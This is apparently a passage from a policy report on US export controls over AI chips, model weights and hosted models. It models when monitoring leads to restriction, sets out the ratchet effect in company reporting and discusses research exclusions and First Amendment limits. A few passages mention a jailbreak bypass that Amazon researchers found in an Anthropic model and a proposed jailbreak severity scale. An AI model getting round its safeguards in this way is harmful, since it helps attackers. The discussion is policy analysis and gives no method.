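- delay before restricting detected dangers: 0.2 × 0.8 × 5 = 0.8
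- missed dangers: 0.2 × 0.2 × 40 = 1.6
- needless restrictions: 0.8 × 0.25 × 10 = 2

The total is 5.4, still well below 8. If companies withheld bad results for fear of a restriction, detection would fall and the loss would rise.

Officials restrict the technology 36 percent of the time (0.16 + 0.20). More than half of these restrictions are mistakes, but acting on the alarms is still sensible because missing a danger does four times as much harm as a needless restriction. Monitoring raises the chance of restriction to 36 percent if the government would otherwise never have restricted the technology, and lowers it to 36 percent if the government would otherwise have restricted it at once.

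In the example, officials who followed the monitoring results would restrict only 80 percent of the time even if every technology were dangerous. With perfect monitoring, they would restrict exactly as often as they found danger. So if restriction nearly always follows monitoring, either danger is very common or officials aren't basing their decisions on the results. A government that expected danger 95 percent of the time would have little reason to monitor, because restricting immediately would lose only 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 on average, less than the cost of monitoring.

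Officials could also restrict temporarily and monitor during the restriction, which is closer to what BIS did with chips. This avoids the delay cost but burdens harmless technologies for a while. With perfect information, it is better than monitoring first if the temporary restriction costs a harmless technology less than 1.25. If delay cost 20 instead of 5, that threshold would rise to 5. Officials who expect stockpiling or theft while they wait have a reasonable argument for restricting first, provided they lift restrictions that prove unnecessary.

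### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can control a technology most easily when it is new, but then know too little about its harms to justify controlling it. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* quotes him as saying that by the time the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow". In the worked example, this means that the cost of delay rises over time. With the imperfect monitoring described above, officials would do better to restrict at once if delay cost more than about 21.

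Monitoring can help officials understand a technology sooner, but it doesn't by itself keep the technology controllable. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies assumptions about time, knowledge and power behind the dilemma, and notes that Collingridge himself criticized it and suggested ways to keep technologies controllable. The assumption about time fits some parts of AI better than others. Control over published weights largely disappears on the day of release. A hosted model stays under its developer's control, and Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for everyone three days after launch, though doing so was costly. Chips fall in between, since officials can't easily take back a chip in Shenzhen but can still stop the next shipment.

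If the possible harms are equal, these differences make it more reasonable to monitor first with hosted models than with open weights. Releasing a hosted model to a small group, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, also lets people learn about it while they can still withdraw it.

### The cases side by side

The table brings together the AI cases and the comparable ones, including a few in which officials collected nothing before they acted.

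| Case | Monitored | Restricted | Interval | Same object? | Information used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, 2022–23 | Comments on first limits | More chips and countries | About a year, after first limits | Yes | Mainly for details |
| Model weights, 2024–25 | Survey of developers | Exports of closed weights | About a year | Yes | No public evidence |
| H20 chips, 2025 | No notices required | Sales to China | – | – | – |
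| Anthropic's models, 2026 | Pre-launch tests | Foreign access | 3 days after launch | Yes | Amazon's report mattered more |
| Cloud access, 2026 | No customer reports collected | Chips for some data centers | – | – | – |
| Soybeans, 1973 | Planned exports | Exports | 14 days | Yes | Yes |
| Scrap metal, 1973 | Planned exports | Exports | About 6 weeks | Yes | Apparently |
| Wheat, corn and rice, 1973 | Planned exports | Nothing that year | – | – | – |
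| Computers, 1998 | Planned sales | Individual sales | Up to 10 days | Yes | Yes |
| Rare earths, 2023–25 | Exports | Seven elements | About 17 months | Mostly | No public evidence |
| Investment in China, 2025 | Deals below the ban | Deals above it | None | Different level | No public evidence |
| Emerging technologies, 2018 | Public views | Some items | About 6 months to the first | Partly | Little sign of it |
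| Brain-computer interfaces, 2021 | Public and expert views | Apparently nothing | – | – | – |
| Cryptography papers, 1981 | Voluntary submissions | No compulsory review | – | – | – |
| Encryption products, 1990s | Designs and sales | Exports, later eased | Limit came first | Yes | Other evidence mattered more |
| Intrusion software, 2015–21 | Comments on a draft | A narrower set of exports | About 6 years | Yes | Yes, to narrow the rule |
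| H200 chips, 2026 | Performance, customers, security | Sales to China, later eased | Limit came first | Yes | No public evidence |
| Chips for the UAE, 2026 | Buyers' suitability | Exports, later eased for some | Limit came first | Yes | Partly |

Reports most clearly helped to produce restrictions on soybeans, scrap metal and individual computer sales. In all three cases, the restriction came within weeks, and officials already had a legal test or procedure for turning a report into a restriction. The 2024 AI reporting proposal had no such test or procedure. No law specified which red-team results would justify an export control, so even after alarming reports, officials would still have had to decide separately whether to impose one.

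### Why the cases cannot give a rate

Dividing the restrictions in the table by the number of cases would not reliably show how often reporting rules lead to restrictions. People write about a reporting rule when it leads to an embargo or a political fight, and rarely when companies file forms for twenty years and nothing happens.

The distortion can be large. If ten of 100 reporting rules lead to restrictions, and historians remember nine of those ten but only six of the other 90, the histories will contain 15 cases. A researcher who reads them will conclude that 60 percent of reporting rules lead to restrictions, when the true figure is 10 percent.

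The number of cases is also small, and many involve the same agency and the same worry about China, so they are not independent. Even in a random sample of 18 independent cases, three escalations would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4 to 41 percent for the true escalation rate.

### Drinking water: a regulator that announces its refusals

American drinking-water law comes closer to providing a real rate, because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must announce decisions not to regulate a contaminant. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Contaminants Under the Safe Drinking Water Act (SDWA)* (2024), every five years the EPA must list up to 30 unregulated contaminants for water systems to test for and decide, for at least five candidates, whether to regulate each one. To regulate a contaminant, the EPA must find that it may harm health, that it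 occurs often enough and at high enough levels to matter, and that regulation offers a meaningful chance to reduce the risk.

The EPA has usually decided not to regulate the drinking water contaminants it has reviewed. *Report on the Chemical Regulation Process Under the Safe Drinking Water Act* (2026), by PEER, an advocacy group for public employees, counts final decisions on 41 chemicals, of which the EPA chose to regulate three, or 7 percent. The count agrees with the Congressional Research Service's figures up to 2021, and the EPA's *Announcement of Final Regulatory Determinations for Contaminants* (2026) covers nine later decisions, all against regulation. The agency's usual reasons were that tests had seldom found the contaminant, that it occurred only in certain regions, or that it posed little risk to health.

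That 7 percent excludes four related chemicals that the EPA regulated outside the regular cycle in 2024. Including them raises the share to 7 of 45, or 16 percent. The agency has monitored 122 chemicals and has never decided whether to regulate most of them. Even after the EPA decides to regulate a chemical, setting a limit may take years. It decided in 2011 to regulate perchlorate, a chemical used in rocket fuel, but didn't propose a limit until 2019. It withdrew the decision in 2020, lost in court in 2023 and proposed a limit again in 2026.

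The system also replaced a much stricter one. In 1986, Congress ordered the EPA to regulate 83 contaminants within three years and 25 more every three years after that. The agency issued or revised limits for more than 80 before Congress abandoned the schedule as unworkable in 1996. The EPA restricted contaminants much less often once the law required evidence about each one before regulating it. Monitoring was probably only part of the reason, since the 1996 law also gave more weight to costs and the EPA had already regulated many of the obvious hazards.

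Monitoring may well lead to restriction at a different rate in export controls than it does at the EPA. A laboratory can measure how much of a chemical is in the water and compare it with a level thought to be safe, but there is no agreed safe level for a model's ability to help with a cyberattack. Export control officials, unlike the EPA, also have to worry that a foreign rival will stockpile what they plan to restrict while they take public comments.

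### What would a proper count need?

No published study seems to have counted how often BIS inquiries become rules, or how often reporting rules in general lead to restrictions, though there are studies of related questions.

The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Early but Not Often* (2019) found that federal agencies had issued an average of 13 advance notices a year for significant rules since 1993, and that such a notice preceded fewer than 5 percent of significant rules. These figures don't show how many notices led to rules, a question the center named as a subject for further research.

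Wagner, West and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamic Rulemaking*, followed 183 rules from three agencies and found that the agencies had revised 73 percent of them at least once, with 462 revisions in all. Many revisions were trivial, and the figure does not separate revisions that tightened rules from those that loosened them. One supposed correction to a construction safety rule changed "should" to "shall", which apparently turned advice into a legal requirement. A researcher who relied on the titles of rules would miss that kind of change. The study also left out proposals that agencies withdrew.

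A better dataset would include every BIS inquiry, survey and reporting rule from the past thirty years, whatever happened next. Researchers would follow each one forward for the same length of time and record:

- whether BIS actually collected the information or only proposed to;
- whether it later tightened, loosened or left alone its controls on the same object;
- whether officials cited the information or changed their plans after receiving it;
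- what else happened in the meantime, such as a war, a smuggling case or a new agreement with allies.

A five-year period would be long enough to capture the soybean case but not the intrusion software case, and many recent AI measures are too new to count as cases where no restriction followed. Researchers would also need a comparison group of technologies that worried officials about as much but prompted no inquiry. Without one, they could measure how often restriction follows monitoring, but not whether monitoring made it more likely.

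Much of the work is feasible. Leahey's *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* describes a collection of more than 520,000 Federal Register documents from 2016 to 2026. Leahey matched 954 proposed rules with their final versions and found that only 32 percent of the proposed obligations survived in recognizable form, though some of the others may have survived in different words. The matching covers only proposals that agencies finished, so it would exclude the AI reporting rule proposed in 2024. Researchers could add unfinished proposals from the same public record.

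"Is informed" letters and confidential survey answers would be harder to include. BIS could help by publishing the number of letters it sends and the kinds of technology they cover, without naming the companies.

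## What does the pattern mean for AI developers and cloud providers?

AI developers and cloud providers have to decide how much to tell the government without knowing how likely a report is to lead to a restriction. Economists who studied a similar problem in central planning and regulation found that sources tell a regulator less when it can't promise not to use the information against them.

### The ratchet effect

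A factory manager in a planned economy who beats this year's target can expect a higher one next year, so he has a reason to hold back. In *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, Weitzman (1980) called this way of setting targets an almost universal feature of economic planning. In *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) studied a planner who cannot commit to how he will revise the terms. They showed that he may start by offering firms better terms than he otherwise would, to get them to reveal what they can do.

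Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, proved that even good terms may not be enough. In their model, a firm carries out the same project twice, and each time:

cost = β − effort

A less efficient firm has a higher β. The regulator sees the firm's cost but not its β or its effort. If the firm reveals its β the first time, the regulator will pay it just enough the second time to keep it from quitting, so the firm will make no profit then.

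If the firm instead pretends that its β is higher by a small amount, x, it loses very little at first, roughly in proportion to x², because a small departure from the best choice does little harm. But it gains about x the second time, because the regulator expects less of it. The gain exceeds the loss if x is small enough, so no payment scheme can get every type of firm to fully reveal its β.

The problem disappears if the regulator can commit to offering the same terms twice. Laffont and Tirole doubted that regulators usually can, partly because "the current administration cannot bind future ones". Competition can also help. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) describes an experiment on pay and output in which substantial ratchet effects nearly vanished with competition in the labor market. But an American AI developer has no rival export-control agency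 to report to.

The comparison with AI is inexact because a developer would be hiding a danger rather than its own efficiency, and because the 2024 proposal would have made reports compulsory. But a company can obey a reporting rule and still reveal little by running fewer tests or describing the results vaguely. Soybean exporters seem to have reported their orders honestly in 1973, but an order for soybeans is easier to audit than an account of how much a model could help an attacker.

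### When would a company volunteer information?

Suppose candor is worth 1 to a company, perhaps because officials help it fix a weakness. A restriction would cost it 10, and r is the chance that a report brings one. The value of reporting is then:

1 − 10r

The company reports voluntarily only if r is at most 0.1. If r is 0.4, reporting is worth 1 − 4 = −3, so the expected penalty for not reporting must be at least 3. If officials catch a quarter of the companies that don't report, the fine must be at least 12, which is more than the restriction would cost.

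Nobody knows r for AI. If it matched the share of reviewed drinking-water contaminants that the EPA decided to regulate, it would be 0.07 or 0.16, depending on how one counts. The company would report at 0.07 but not at 0.16.

The calculation also assumes that a company faces no risk of restriction if it stays silent. If officials might learn of the problem anyway, r should include only the risk that reporting adds. Suppose the chance of restriction is 40 percent if the company reports and 35 percent if it doesn't. Reporting then adds only 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 to the expected cost, and the company is better off reporting. A developer with a public model may be closer to this situation because outsiders can also find problems, as Amazon's researchers did when they found the bypass in Anthropic's model that led to the June 2026 controls.

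### Sharing information to end a restriction

The June controls also gave companies a reason to disclose more, because Commerce lifted them after Anthropic promised to share information and work with the government. In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said of Anthropic, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side," according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

Suppose the restriction in the example is already in force, and sharing information raises the chance of ending it from 30 to 70 percent. Sharing is then worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, in addition to the usual value of candor. A company that kept quiet before the restriction could therefore have a strong reason to talk afterwards, but it would also need the staff to do so. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes "intense, daily talks" between Anthropic and the government, which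 a small developer might struggle to keep up.

The settlement didn't remove the ratchet effect, though. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter of June 30 lets Commerce consider reimposing the license requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. The letter contains no criteria for that decision and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic has also committed to reporting malicious activity, and Commerce could treat such a report as a change in circumstances and reimpose the requirement.

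### Five safeguards for reported information

U.S. export-control law already protects certain information that companies submit, such as license applications, from public disclosure, and the Defense Production Act protects survey answers. CCIA, a technology trade association, asked BIS to make these protections explicit for the AI reports. Confidentiality keeps trade secrets from competitors and doesn't delay the government, but it makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the government relied on the reports when it imposed a restriction.

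It also does little about the ratchet effect, because officials can still read the reports. The Department of Justice's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* concluded that, under an earlier export law, Commerce could pass information to law-enforcement and intelligence agencies without first finding that this served the national interest. Congress can obtain information too, and the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee has published details from chip license applications. In 2024, OpenAI asked BIS to use the reports only for one stated purpose. That limit would have addressed the ratchet effect more directly, but officials who read about a serious danger would then have had to ignore it or find the same evidence elsewhere.

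Another safeguard is to have one office receive the reports and a different one impose restrictions. American aviation works this way. Pilots report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator does not use the reports to punish them unless they concern accidents or crimes. This would be hard to copy for AI because there are so few frontier developers that officials could probably guess whose model a report described. The roles are already partly separate, since CAISI tests models and BIS restricts exports, but both belong to the Commerce Department, whose Secretary signed the letter to Anthropic. A stricter separation would slow the government's response in an emergency. None of the proposals described so far includes one, although OpenAI's comes close.

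Expiry dates would reduce the harm from a mistaken restriction. If a 30-day limit cut the harm from 10 to 2, the company in the example would report even at r = 0.4, because 1 − 0.8 is still positive. Lutnick's first letter had no end date. The four House members who questioned it asked for criteria and a timeline for restoring access, according to the Office of Representative Liccardo, but did not propose a fixed end date. This seems the easiest of the five safeguards to combine with fast action, since officials can restrict at once and justify an extension later. However, foreign buyers might wait for the restriction to expire, or officials might renew it routinely.

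Published triggers would tell developers which results lead to a limit. The House members wanted to know what standards and evidence Commerce had used and how developers could tell whether their own models were at risk. Anthropic observes that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a severity scale with four criteria:

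- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily someone could find or obtain it.

By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would score low on the first criterion because other models could do the same things. That is a reason to have independent experts set the scores, since the companies designing the scale also sell the models.

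A trigger helps developers whose results fall clearly below it. But if results above it are certain to bring a restriction, a developer with such results would lose 9 by volunteering them (1 − 10), so the government would still need its own tests. Companies may also aim just below the threshold, as Nvidia did with the H20. And a published list can't include dangers nobody has thought of yet.

Finally, the government could protect companies that report in good faith. BIS already treats a company's disclosure of its own violations as a reason for a lower penalty, but it can still restrict the product. Giving companies a short period to fix a reported problem before any restriction applies would protect them more. The House members asked whether Anthropic had been given this chance. Attackers might exploit the weakness during those few days, though the developer of a hosted model could switch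 off the affected feature in the meantime.

Companies would have more reason to trust these safeguards if Congress wrote them into law, because a new administration can drop an agency's promise more easily than a statute.

### Preparation for cloud providers

Cloud providers now need to count computing power by where their customers are headquartered. For each customer, a provider has to know which chips the customer uses, in which data centers, and where the customer's ultimate parent company is based. The provider then has to compare the total across linked sites with the limit of 12 million TPP, and recalculate when the customer's use changes.

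It isn't entirely clear whose computing power belongs in the total. Morrison Foerster describes the limit as applying to power provided to "companies" with headquarters or parents in the listed places, while Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* refers to "an entity". Suppose three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s from the same data center:

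- Each customer: 300 × 15,800 = 4,740,000 TPP
- All three together: 3 × 4,740,000 = 14,220,000 TPP

The customers' combined computing power exceeds the limit, although no single customer's does. A cautious provider would track both each customer's total and the combined total until BIS clarifies the rule. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies use the comment period to raise the issue of how BIS adds up computing power. It also warns suppliers outside the United States that the usual exemption for foreign-made products with a small share of American content does not apply.

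Providers also have to trace ownership for other rules, such as the license requirement for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. A September 2025 rule uses a different test, extending some restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties. BIS suspended this rule until November 9, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025), so companies need to check whether it now applies. Recording only where a customer's parent is based would not be enough, because a listed owner may hold half of a company without being based in China.

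Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* recommends checking that a buyer has enough power, cooling and floor space for the chips it orders. It also advises providers to log who used their machines, when and from where, and to write contracts that let them audit or suspend a customer. Recent prosecutions show why such checks matter. Prosecutors allege that ALX Solutions, a California company, sent chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia. The company was formed 20 days after BIS began requiring licenses for the chips it sold, and much of its money came from companies not named on the shipping papers. In another case, smugglers allegedly relabeled chips and declared them as "adapters".

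### Preparation for developers and their business customers

Anthropic shut off a model for everyone. To avoid doing the same, a developer needs to know in advance which users and employees are foreign nationals, and which of them are exempt as permanent residents. This information would make a narrower shutdown possible, but collecting it reduces privacy. Users may also give false answers, so Commerce might not accept a narrower shutdown.

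Businesses that build on a model have a related problem, because their software may call it without anyone choosing it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises them to map which products call which model, including calls made under alternative names or as an automatic backup. For instance, a coding tool that always switches to the newest model could have begun using Fable 5 the day it was released and passed its answers to engineers in several countries. The firm also recommends identifying which foreign employees and contractors have access, preparing to reroute requests, and recording when access stopped and what replaced it.

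Switching models quickly can create problems. A hospital or bank may have tested and approved only one model for a task, and its contracts may limit where its data can go. Approving a second model before the first becomes unavailable would help.

Spencer Fane points out that the 18-day shutdown was too long for the credits that contracts usually offer after an outage, but perhaps too short to justify ending a contract. It suggests remedies that increase with the length of the interruption, from notice and lower fees to a right to end the contract. Contracts should also settle who pays if the government requires stricter safeguards that block more harmless requests.

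### The position of foreign customers

Foreign customers bear more of this risk than American ones, some of whom regained access to Mythos 5 first. The shutdown also weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies, according to Axios. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and argued for more European control over AI.

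A German manufacturer that used Fable 5 could add a second American supplier, which would have helped in June but would not protect it from a control on all American frontier models. An open-weight model on the manufacturer's own computers would be a safer backup because nobody could switch it off remotely, but it may be less capable, and the manufacturer would have to pay for hardware and maintenance. HSF Kramer advises businesses to review their contracts and contingency plans for the risk of losing access. It notes that multinational teams also face this risk internally, since an American office might have access to a tool that it is not allowed to share with foreign colleagues.

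### Which signals came before a limit?

Companies can also watch for signs of a coming restriction, but the record is mixed.

| Signal | A new or wider limit followed | No tighter general limit so far |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical threshold for reporting | AI training compute, 2023: closed weights about 15 months later | Computer speed, 1998; investment in Chinese AI, 2025 |
| Request for comments on an existing control | Chip limits, 2022: about a year later; cloud access, 2023: about three years later | – |
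| Request for comments on a technology | Emerging technologies, 2018: items in at least 5 of 14 categories | Brain-computer interfaces, 2021; open-weight models, 2024 |
| License condition that requires customer details | Remote users of H200 chips, January 2026: cloud control ten months later | – |

Four of these nine signals have not led to a tighter general limit, though the investment rule is less than two years old. BIS never enforced the control on closed weights, so that signal was also partly misleading. Nine cases that attracted attention can't give a reliable error rate. Still, requests about gaps in an existing control have been a better warning than requests about a new technology, because in the gap cases officials had already decided the activity was dangerous and were asking how buyers got around the limit.

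The H200 license condition was an unusually specific warning of the later cloud control. It required a list of remote users that included any whose ultimate parent was based in China or seven other places, according to the Federal Register. The cloud control used a similar headquarters test, although BIS had applied one to chip sales since 2023.

Bills are harder to interpret. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22 in January 2026, and BIS restricted cloud access without waiting for the Senate. It also controlled model weights after the ENFORCE Act had stalled. A bill's failure is therefore little reassurance if BIS thinks existing law already lets it act. Press leaks have been more precise but may come late. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* appeared only days before the rule.

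Official assurances have misled companies too. BIS's opinion that cloud computing fell outside its rules stood for almost 18 years, long enough for companies to build businesses on it. Trump's order of June 2, 2026 disclaimed mandatory licensing, but Commerce wrote to Anthropic ten days later.

Neither the H20 restriction nor the order to Anthropic followed any of the signals in the table, and in both cases the government told the company directly instead of publishing a rule. Spencer Fane suggests that customers ask AI vendors to confirm in their contracts that no "is informed" letter is pending or threatened, and to promise prompt notice if one arrives.

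## What does it mean for researchers and open publication?

Most academic AI research lies outside US export controls because researchers are free to publish it, so they can share it with colleagues in any country without asking BIS. They can lose this protection by agreeing to keep part of their work private, even for safety reasons.

### Three exclusions

Published information is outside the EAR. *§ 734.7 Published*, in the government's online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), treats technology or software as published when the public can obtain it and pass it on without restriction. Making it available in a library, at an open conference or on a public website is enough. Authors who intend to publish can also send a manuscript or dataset to co-authors, editors, reviewers and conference organizers, in the United States or abroad.

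The results of fundamental research are also outside the EAR, even before publication, if the researchers intend to publish them. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, and for which the researchers have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. A third exclusion covers what students learn in a university's catalog courses and teaching laboratories.

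The research exclusion reflects a presidential directive from 1985. UIDP's *Contract Accord 7*, a guide for universities and their industry partners, quotes the directive's central rule that the government should classify federally funded fundamental research if national security requires controlling it. The directive makes an exception for restrictions in US statutes. Other countries also generally exempt basic research, according to SIPRI, though some researchers may not realize they can be exporters.

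### Where the exclusions end

The research exclusion covers results, but not controlled technology that researchers receive to do the work. If a company lends a university its unpublished weights, the university's plan to publish a paper does not exempt the weights. The University of California warns its researchers that a nondisclosure agreement covering controlled information may make a license necessary.

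A sponsor may briefly delay a paper to protect a patent, or check it for the sponsor's own confidential information, but a project loses the exclusion if the sponsor has a general right to veto publication. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, says a project also loses the exclusion if its researchers accept limits on the citizenship of team members.

Companies can do fundamental research too, but once a company or university decides to keep its results proprietary, those results can become subject to the EAR. Most work on closed models falls into this category.

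Exporting results that are subject to the EAR does not always require a license. Now that BIS has removed its list entry for model weights, exporting a general-purpose model usually requires a license only because of who will receive it, what they will do with it, or an "is informed" letter from BIS.

### A laboratory with foreign members

Suppose a laboratory borrows model weights from a company, and exporting them requires a license for China but not for India. The laboratory has a Chinese postdoctoral researcher and an Indian doctoral student, neither of whom is a US permanent resident. Letting the postdoc examine the weights would probably be a deemed export to China, while the student could work with them without a license. Both could read the results if the laboratory was free to publish them.

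Export rules assign researchers to the country of their most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so someone who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a conversation can release technology just as a file can, and knowingly giving someone a password that will release controlled technology requires the same permission as handing over the technology. Storing a properly encrypted copy abroad is not an export if nobody else has the means to decrypt it, but the laboratory may not deliberately store it in an arms-embargoed country.

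### Reports on foreign quantum researchers

In September 2024, BIS began requiring licenses to export certain quantum computers, components and related technology. The deemed-export rule would normally have required laboratories to obtain licenses for many of their Chinese and Russian researchers. BIS instead issued a general license that lets people from these and other countries of concern work with the technology if their employer or university reports on them.

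eCFR's *§ 743.8 Reporting on quantum deemed exports and deemed reexports* sets out the terms. Each report must describe the technology and give all the personal information that a license application would require. Reports for each calendar year are due by February 1. When a foreign researcher leaves, the laboratory has 30 days to tell BIS and to state, if it knows, whether that person is going to work in a country of concern. A move from one American university to another also requires a report.

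The Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted to avoid disrupting research while giving the government "necessary visibility and oversight". JD Supra's *BIS Implements New Controls on Additive Manufacturing, Quantum Computing* notes that the bureau was also concerned about losing foreign talent. The same rule was stricter about an advanced transistor technology. For people from the countries of concern, the general license for that technology covered only those a company already employed on September 6, 2024, while the quantum license also covers later hires.

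This case gives some support to the design claim. When the Bureau of Industry and Security created the reports, it was openly considering a stricter limit, and it asked the public what would happen if it removed the quantum license, either in that rule or later. But asking what harm a limit would do doesn't show that the bureau planned to impose one.

The terms do not seem to have changed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still had the license in its regulations on November 28, 2026, and the reporting section showed no amendments as of June. So more than two years of reporting have not led to a general tightening of the rules for foreign quantum researchers. BIS had already restricted exports of the equipment when it created the reporting requirement.

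### A university group releases model weights

Suppose a university group trains a model and posts the weights on a public website, with no limits on copying. The weights then count as published and fall outside the EAR. If the group always intended to publish them and accepted no restrictions, the research exclusion also covered them before they were posted.

A restricted release has less protection from export controls than an open one. If a research group gives its model weights only to approved researchers who promise not to pass them on, the weights are not "published", and sending them to a researcher in Brazil is an export. The group probably wouldn't need a license today, but a future control could apply to its weights. A group that had released everything publicly would be exempt unless BIS also changed the definition of "published".

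It is unsettled whether BIS could stop a planned release of model weights by sending the group a letter the day before. Under official guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), an author could send a paper to a foreign publisher without a license because the EAR did not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". By that reasoning, posting the weights would itself be exempt. But BIS has since replaced this guidance, and no court seems to have applied the reasoning to weights.

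### A foreign doctoral student uses a controlled model

Suppose Commerce again requires a license before foreign nationals can use a hosted American model, as it did in June 2026. An Indian student at a university in Texas wants to use the model for research she plans to publish. That plan protects her results but doesn't give her a right to use the model.

A deemed export requires a release of technology, and the June order left open whether using a hosted model releases the model's technology. The student has a good argument that it doesn't, because she would have access to the model's capabilities without possessing its technology, a distinction Reddie draws.

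The essay in the Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could have invoked the exclusion for published software. This argument is weaker because customers could use Fable 5 but not copy it. The essay also points out that the emergency-powers law behind many US sanctions bars the government from restricting "informational materials". Export-control law has no such limit, so the student might have a better defense if the government used sanctions instead.

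The provider would probably block her account, whatever the correct reading of the law. Her supervisor should not lend her a login, because if a court decided that access was a release, the supervisor could be liable for knowingly giving her the means of access.

The student could also create an export problem by pasting a company's controlled chip design into the model. Latham & Watkins describes a 2011 opinion in which BIS concluded that a cloud provider did not need deemed-export licenses for foreign technicians who could see customers' controlled data, because the provider was not the exporter. The university might therefore be responsible for what its student uploads.

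### A safety researcher warns a government before publishing

If a researcher at an American university finds a way to make several models give useful help with cyberattacks, she may want to warn governments before she publishes. Telling an American official in the United States is not an export, but telling the UK's AI Security Institute could be. The publication rule's list of recipients for unpublished work does not include governments.

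She would do better to rely on the research exclusion, which does not limit who may receive the results. If she is free to publish and intends to, she can send them to the British institute. She can also voluntarily submit the paper for US government review and keep the exclusion, as long as she releases it in line with the review "and any resulting controls". That condition is stricter than the terms of the voluntary cryptography review of 1981, whose participants could reject the government's advice and publish anyway.

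The provision on voluntary review mentions only the US government. If a researcher promised the British government not to publish for 90 days, BIS might treat the promise as a restriction that suspends the exclusion for those 90 days. It is also unclear whether an informal agreement to wait while a developer fixes the problem would count as a restriction. A researcher employed by an AI company has less freedom to publish, because the company can decide to keep the finding proprietary.

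Even without the exclusion, a researcher would need a license only if a specific control applied to her finding, and most methods of prompting a model are probably not on any list. The larger risk may be that a warning leads to a restriction on the model, as happened in June, and cuts off the foreign experts who would otherwise help check the warning.

### The encryption cases

Two academics challenged the encryption controls of the 1990s as limits on free speech. When Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sought to publish an encryption program, the State Department told him he needed a license. In 1999, a federal appeals court ruled for him in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, reasoning that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other. It found the licensing system an unconstitutional prior restraint (a rule that stops speech before it happens) because the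 system gave officials too much discretion and lacked adequate safeguards. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department let him export a printed book chapter containing the code but required a license for the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. But it said the government could regulate what code does if the regulation passed intermediate scrutiny, a moderately demanding test. It returned the case to the lower court because the export rules had changed.

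The EAR still distinguishes between paper and electronic files. A printed book of encryption source code is outside the regulations, while the same code on a disk can be subject to them.

### Are model weights speech?

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that the reasoning about source code does not extend to weights, which work mainly as instructions for machines. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024), in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, add that weights almost never convey a human message, because no person writes them and hardly anyone can understand them. In their view, a law that limits weights because of what a model can do should face intermediate scrutiny at most. That standard requires the law to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and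 to restrict speech no more than that interest requires.

Other writers put more weight on what language models produce. An essay in Lawfare argues that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a claim to count as "pure speech". Restrictions on them would then have to pass strict scrutiny, a test few laws survive. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) also invokes the public's right to information and developers' right to editorial control. CDT (2024), a digital rights group, warned NTIA that the agency might have to tailor any policy on open models to satisfy the First Amendment.

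Salib and his co-authors have the stronger argument about a typical commercial model, because its developers do not intend or even foresee most of its answers. Their argument is weaker for some researchers, such as a scientist who studies how models work and may publish weights so that colleagues can examine them and check her conclusions. That is close to the exchange of ideas that the courts protected in the encryption cases.

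Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way. The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. A censor must decide quickly or go to court, the courts must be able to rule promptly, and the censor must prove that the film is unprotected. If a court treated weights as speech, an order against publishing them that was as open-ended and as hard to challenge in court as the June letter to Anthropic would probably fail these requirements.

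Fair procedure would matter even if model weights received little protection. Salib and colleagues accept that a government could not reject developers' safety certifications without reading them.

### Reporting and permission

Researchers who have to report a model can still publish it, but a permission requirement may prevent them from doing so. Courts are therefore especially suspicious of permission requirements for speech. A duty to report instead raises the question of whether the government may force someone to speak. Courts have been fairly lenient when the government requires businesses to disclose plain facts about their products.

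Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that state laws forcing AI companies to disclose information may violate the First Amendment, and they identify California as an early test. A confidential report to BIS would probably be easier to defend than a public statement, because the company would not have to tell the public something it disagreed with.

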